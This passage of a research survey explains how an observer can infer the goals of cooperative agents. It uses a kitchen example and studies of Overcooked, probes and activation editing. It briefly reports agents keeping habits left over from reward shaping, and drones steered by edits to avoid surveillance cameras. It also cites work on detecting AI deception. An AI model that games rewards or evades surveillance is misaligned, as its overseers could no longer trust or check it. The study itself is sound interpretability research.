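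The observer can also keep the original list and check how well the best hypothesis fits. With *β* = 1, a cook fetching the tomato takes more than eight moves about 10% of the time, and more than twelve about 2% of the time. Ada's eight moves without reaching it are slightly suspicious, and twelve would be much more so. But an observer who rejected "tomato" after twelve moves would be wrong on about one in 50 ordinary trips to fetch it.

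The value of *β* affects both remedies. At *β* = 0.1, the listed hypotheses predict nearly random movement, so almost nothing looks odd. At *β* = 3, a step to the right has a probability of only 0.002 under "tomato", so Ada could set off the alarm by making room for Ben. Neither remedy helps if the unlisted job looks like a listed one. For example, if Ada walks to the left end to open a window, every step fits "tomato".

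A third option is to extend the list from data. The observer could save the episodes that fit badly, group similar ones and add "wiping the counter" as a new sub-task. One episode is not enough, because a hypothesis made to fit eight moves will fit them. The hypothesis also has to predict new moves. In 2018, Albrecht and Stone listed how agents can revise their own models as an open problem.

A list of sub-tasks defined as changes to food and plates will miss some purposes. If Ada steps aside, for example, no object changes, but Ben's next move may become obvious to him. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an action by how it affects teammates' certainty about what to do next and the agreement between their preferences. The score can be calculated without knowing the reward, although it may be less accurate when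 some teammates can't see the action's effects.

### Where odd behaviour comes from

Trained agents can behave oddly for reasons that have nothing to do with an unlisted job.

| Source | What an observer sees | A change that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Private convention from self-play | A pointless action at a regular moment, followed by a particular response from the usual partner | With a new partner, the action gets no response |
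| Leftover of reward shaping | Work that looks useful but no longer helps, such as filling a pot that nobody will empty | The agent continues even when the work is clearly useless |
| Unfamiliar state | Skilled behaviour that suddenly breaks down | The agent recovers when everything is back in its usual place |
| Two agents blocking each other | Matching back-and-forth moves | When one agent leaves, the other walks on |

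In the card game Hanabi, private conventions develop because players can see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that players' strategies often rely on arbitrary signals. A hint about a card's colour might mean "play your oldest card", and an observer who knew only the rules would misunderstand it.

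*Reward shaping* means giving an agent extra rewards for useful steps while it learns. During the first 5 million of 15 million training steps, Mon-Williams and colleagues gave their agent a gradually shrinking reward for putting onions in a pot and cooking the soup. The agent could keep filling pots out of habit after this reward ends. Such habits are a plausible explanation for otherwise unexplained behaviour, but the study's results don't show that this happened.

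There is better evidence that trained agents sometimes pursue pointless goals. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), agents had to decide whether to work towards a goal with a partner. When the partners' goals did not overlap, all the trained agents still pursued cooperative goals to some extent, which was futile. An observer might think such an agent was waiting for help with a joint sub-task. When the goals did overlap, the agents cooperated less than they should have.

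Even an ordinary state can be unfamiliar to an agent. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, noticed that agents trained in Overcooked-AI could fail when someone left irrelevant dishes on the counters. They suggest that once an agent finds a good strategy, it has little reason to explore other situations, so it has no useful response when a partner's behaviour leads to one.

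Wang and colleagues counted back-and-forth moves as "shuffles", along with picking something up and putting it straight back. Ada's eight moves could also be part of a shuffle. To find out, the observer has to look at Ben. If he is moving from side to side in time with her, they are probably trying to pass each other.

### Changing the kitchen to test an explanation

Suppose Ada walks left every time, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to be fetching the tomato or to have a habit of going left. If both explanations give each step the same probability, watching her make 100 salads won't show which is right. But if someone swaps the tomato and the lettuce and Ada takes one step to the right, the probability that she is fetching the tomato rises to 0.88.

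Another test is to block the cook's path. If Ada wants the tomato and a box is in her way, she should go round it. A cook who has only learned to step left may keep walking into the box. The test is useful only if the explanations predict different responses. A cook who stops at the box could still have been fetching the tomato, because the box may have put her in an unfamiliar state.

In an early set of such experiments, Knott and colleagues placed trained agents in ten kinds of situation where the right response was clear, and ran each test 50 times. Some tests put an unusual number of objects on the counters or gave the agent the wrong object to hold. In others, the partner stood still or acted at random, and the agent had to take over its work. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the agents' exact starting positions, because a learned agent's behaviour can depend on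 them.

No trained agent scored above 65%. A handwritten agent that chooses from an explicit list of tasks scored 86% on the tests of unusual states and 95% on those involving a partner's immediate behaviour. It also scored 75% on the tests designed to require memory, although it had almost no memory. Impossible tests alone therefore do not explain the trained agents' low scores.

Agents that started training episodes from situations recorded in games between people generally did better on the tests, but their average reward with new simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so the reward did not show the improvement. However, Knott and colleagues left out situations with more than one reasonable response, which are the ones where an observer most needs help identifying the sub-task. If the partner is holding nothing, for example, fetching a dish and fetching an onion may both be sensible.

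Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a supposed sub-task more directly. Their agent used the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid towards a goal, with the whole grid given as text. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's performance. A simple preference for one direction therefore can't explain its success.

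In another grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Fetching the key therefore depended on the door in most runs, but the key also attracted the agent even when it had no use. An observer who saw only the runs with the door would naturally conclude that the agent fetched the key to open it. This test involved only one agent, so it doesn't show how a partner would affect the result.

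### Reading and changing an agent's internal state

An observer with access to a trained agent's network can look for the sub-task there. Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to look for information about a partner's abilities in an agent's network, although finding such information doesn't show that the agent uses it. They also suggest, but did not try, copying the memory from one episode into another to see whether the agent then adapts faster to the same partner.

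In one experiment, "blind" agents could see only their own position, direction, cell and anything they were holding. With unfamiliar partners, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with only one partner. An agent can therefore adapt to a partner without watching it. But these agents were blind throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what sighted agents rely on.

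Researchers can also miss information in a prediction if they examine only part of it. The prediction test in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* used the partner's predicted change of position. A partner who puts an onion in a pot doesn't change position, so this measure alone can't distinguish that partner from one who is waiting. The predicted number of onions in the pot would distinguish the two.

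#### A difference inside the network may come too late

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show how easily an observer can mistake the result of a choice for its cause. They trained a network without memory to reach a goal by either of two routes. At the fork, the network's input was the same whichever route it was about to take, so its internal activity was the same too. The activity differed only after the agent had chosen a route and reached a different place.

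Three existing methods that try to change behaviour by comparing the network's activity on the two routes failed here. The best of them raised the agent's use of the upper route only from 43% to 49%. Poupart and colleagues' method, which finds the internal changes that would make the desired action more likely, raised it to 82%. They also used it to change specific behaviours of simulated football teams, and the effects carried over to new opponents.

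If Ada were a memoryless network that chose left or right at random, nothing in her internal activity before the first step would show which food she would fetch. A probe trained on whole trips might still appear to find the sub-task, but it could be detecting only which side of the kitchen she was on.

#### What an edit can prove

Changing an agent's internal state and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than only reading that state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines probes with such interventions to study the internal plans of an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In a team, the effects are harder to follow. If an edit sends Ada right instead of left, Ben may change direction too, and Ada then has to respond to him. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends letting the agents play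 on after an edit, because the change in a single action may not show the effect on the whole team.

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) edited the activity of the network that controlled eight simulated drones, without changing its weights. They first used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then selected the features most closely related to a behaviour, such as flying in a square, and trained a second network to adjust them during flight.

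The edits could control the drones' speed and formation. They could also make the drones avoid surveillance cameras, although the original training had involved no cameras. An edit that produces a behaviour doesn't prove that the agent already had the corresponding goal, because the second network may have combined existing abilities into something new.

Even features with recognisable meanings need to be tested. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models that play the negotiation game Diplomacy, notes that earlier research rarely checked whether such features were accurate or useful. To pass such a check, a feature labelled "fetching the tomato" would have to predict what Ada does when the tomato moves.

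### Does a trained agent have goals at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a learned policy has goals or only behaves as if it had them. The question also arises in practice. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation that used records of a large group of agents to infer their goals.

The main argument for attributing goals is that it helps to predict and explain behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's view, this usefulness is itself good evidence that a system is an agent. The paper is responding to the objection that a program is really just a mechanism, even if it is useful to talk as if it had goals.

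As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains, Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in 2018, using Bayesian inference to estimate whether a system was better described as an "agent" or a "device". The comparison between fetching the tomato and habitually stepping left has the same form. An advantage of their method is that it can favour the "device" description, but they tested it only in small grid worlds.

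A poor result may also reflect a lack of ability rather than purpose. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with the best it could achieve with its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random behaviour. If random behaviour produces no salads and Ben could make eight but makes six, he scores 0.75. If six is the most he could make, he scores 1.

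*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. One objection concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. In the salad kitchen, Ada's walk to the left end similarly can't show whether she wants that particular tomato or would take any other.

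Another objection is that an agent's purpose may depend on what it expects others to do. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can watch each other while looking for cheese. If one moves away from the smell, it may be bluffing or just bad at smelling. The second mouse has to reason about the first mouse's reasoning, which may in turn be about the second mouse's reasoning. They point out that this calculation quickly becomes too large, and that simplifying it requires assumptions about the very behaviour the observer is trying to explain.

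An agent's goal is harder to infer when its beliefs are also unknown. If Ada walks left, she may want the tomato, or she may want the lettuce and wrongly believe that it is on the left. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so its actions can be consistent with many combinations of the two.

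An agent may also behave sensibly without representing the rationale that an observer sees in its behaviour. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) points out that this can happen, especially if the behaviour comes from learning instead of planning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of intention that researchers can apply to trained agents. The definition assumes that the agent can be understood as using a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

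These objections weaken a general score for "having goals" more than they weaken the limited claim that Ada is fetching the tomato. If there is only one tomato, Ben doesn't need to know whether she wants that one or any tomato, but he does need to know what she will do if it moves. If she follows it to the other end and goes round a box to reach it, "fetching the tomato" is a useful description, even if she is a network that doesn't know why salads need tomatoes. If she instead keeps stepping left, Ben should plan around the habit and fetch the tomato himself.
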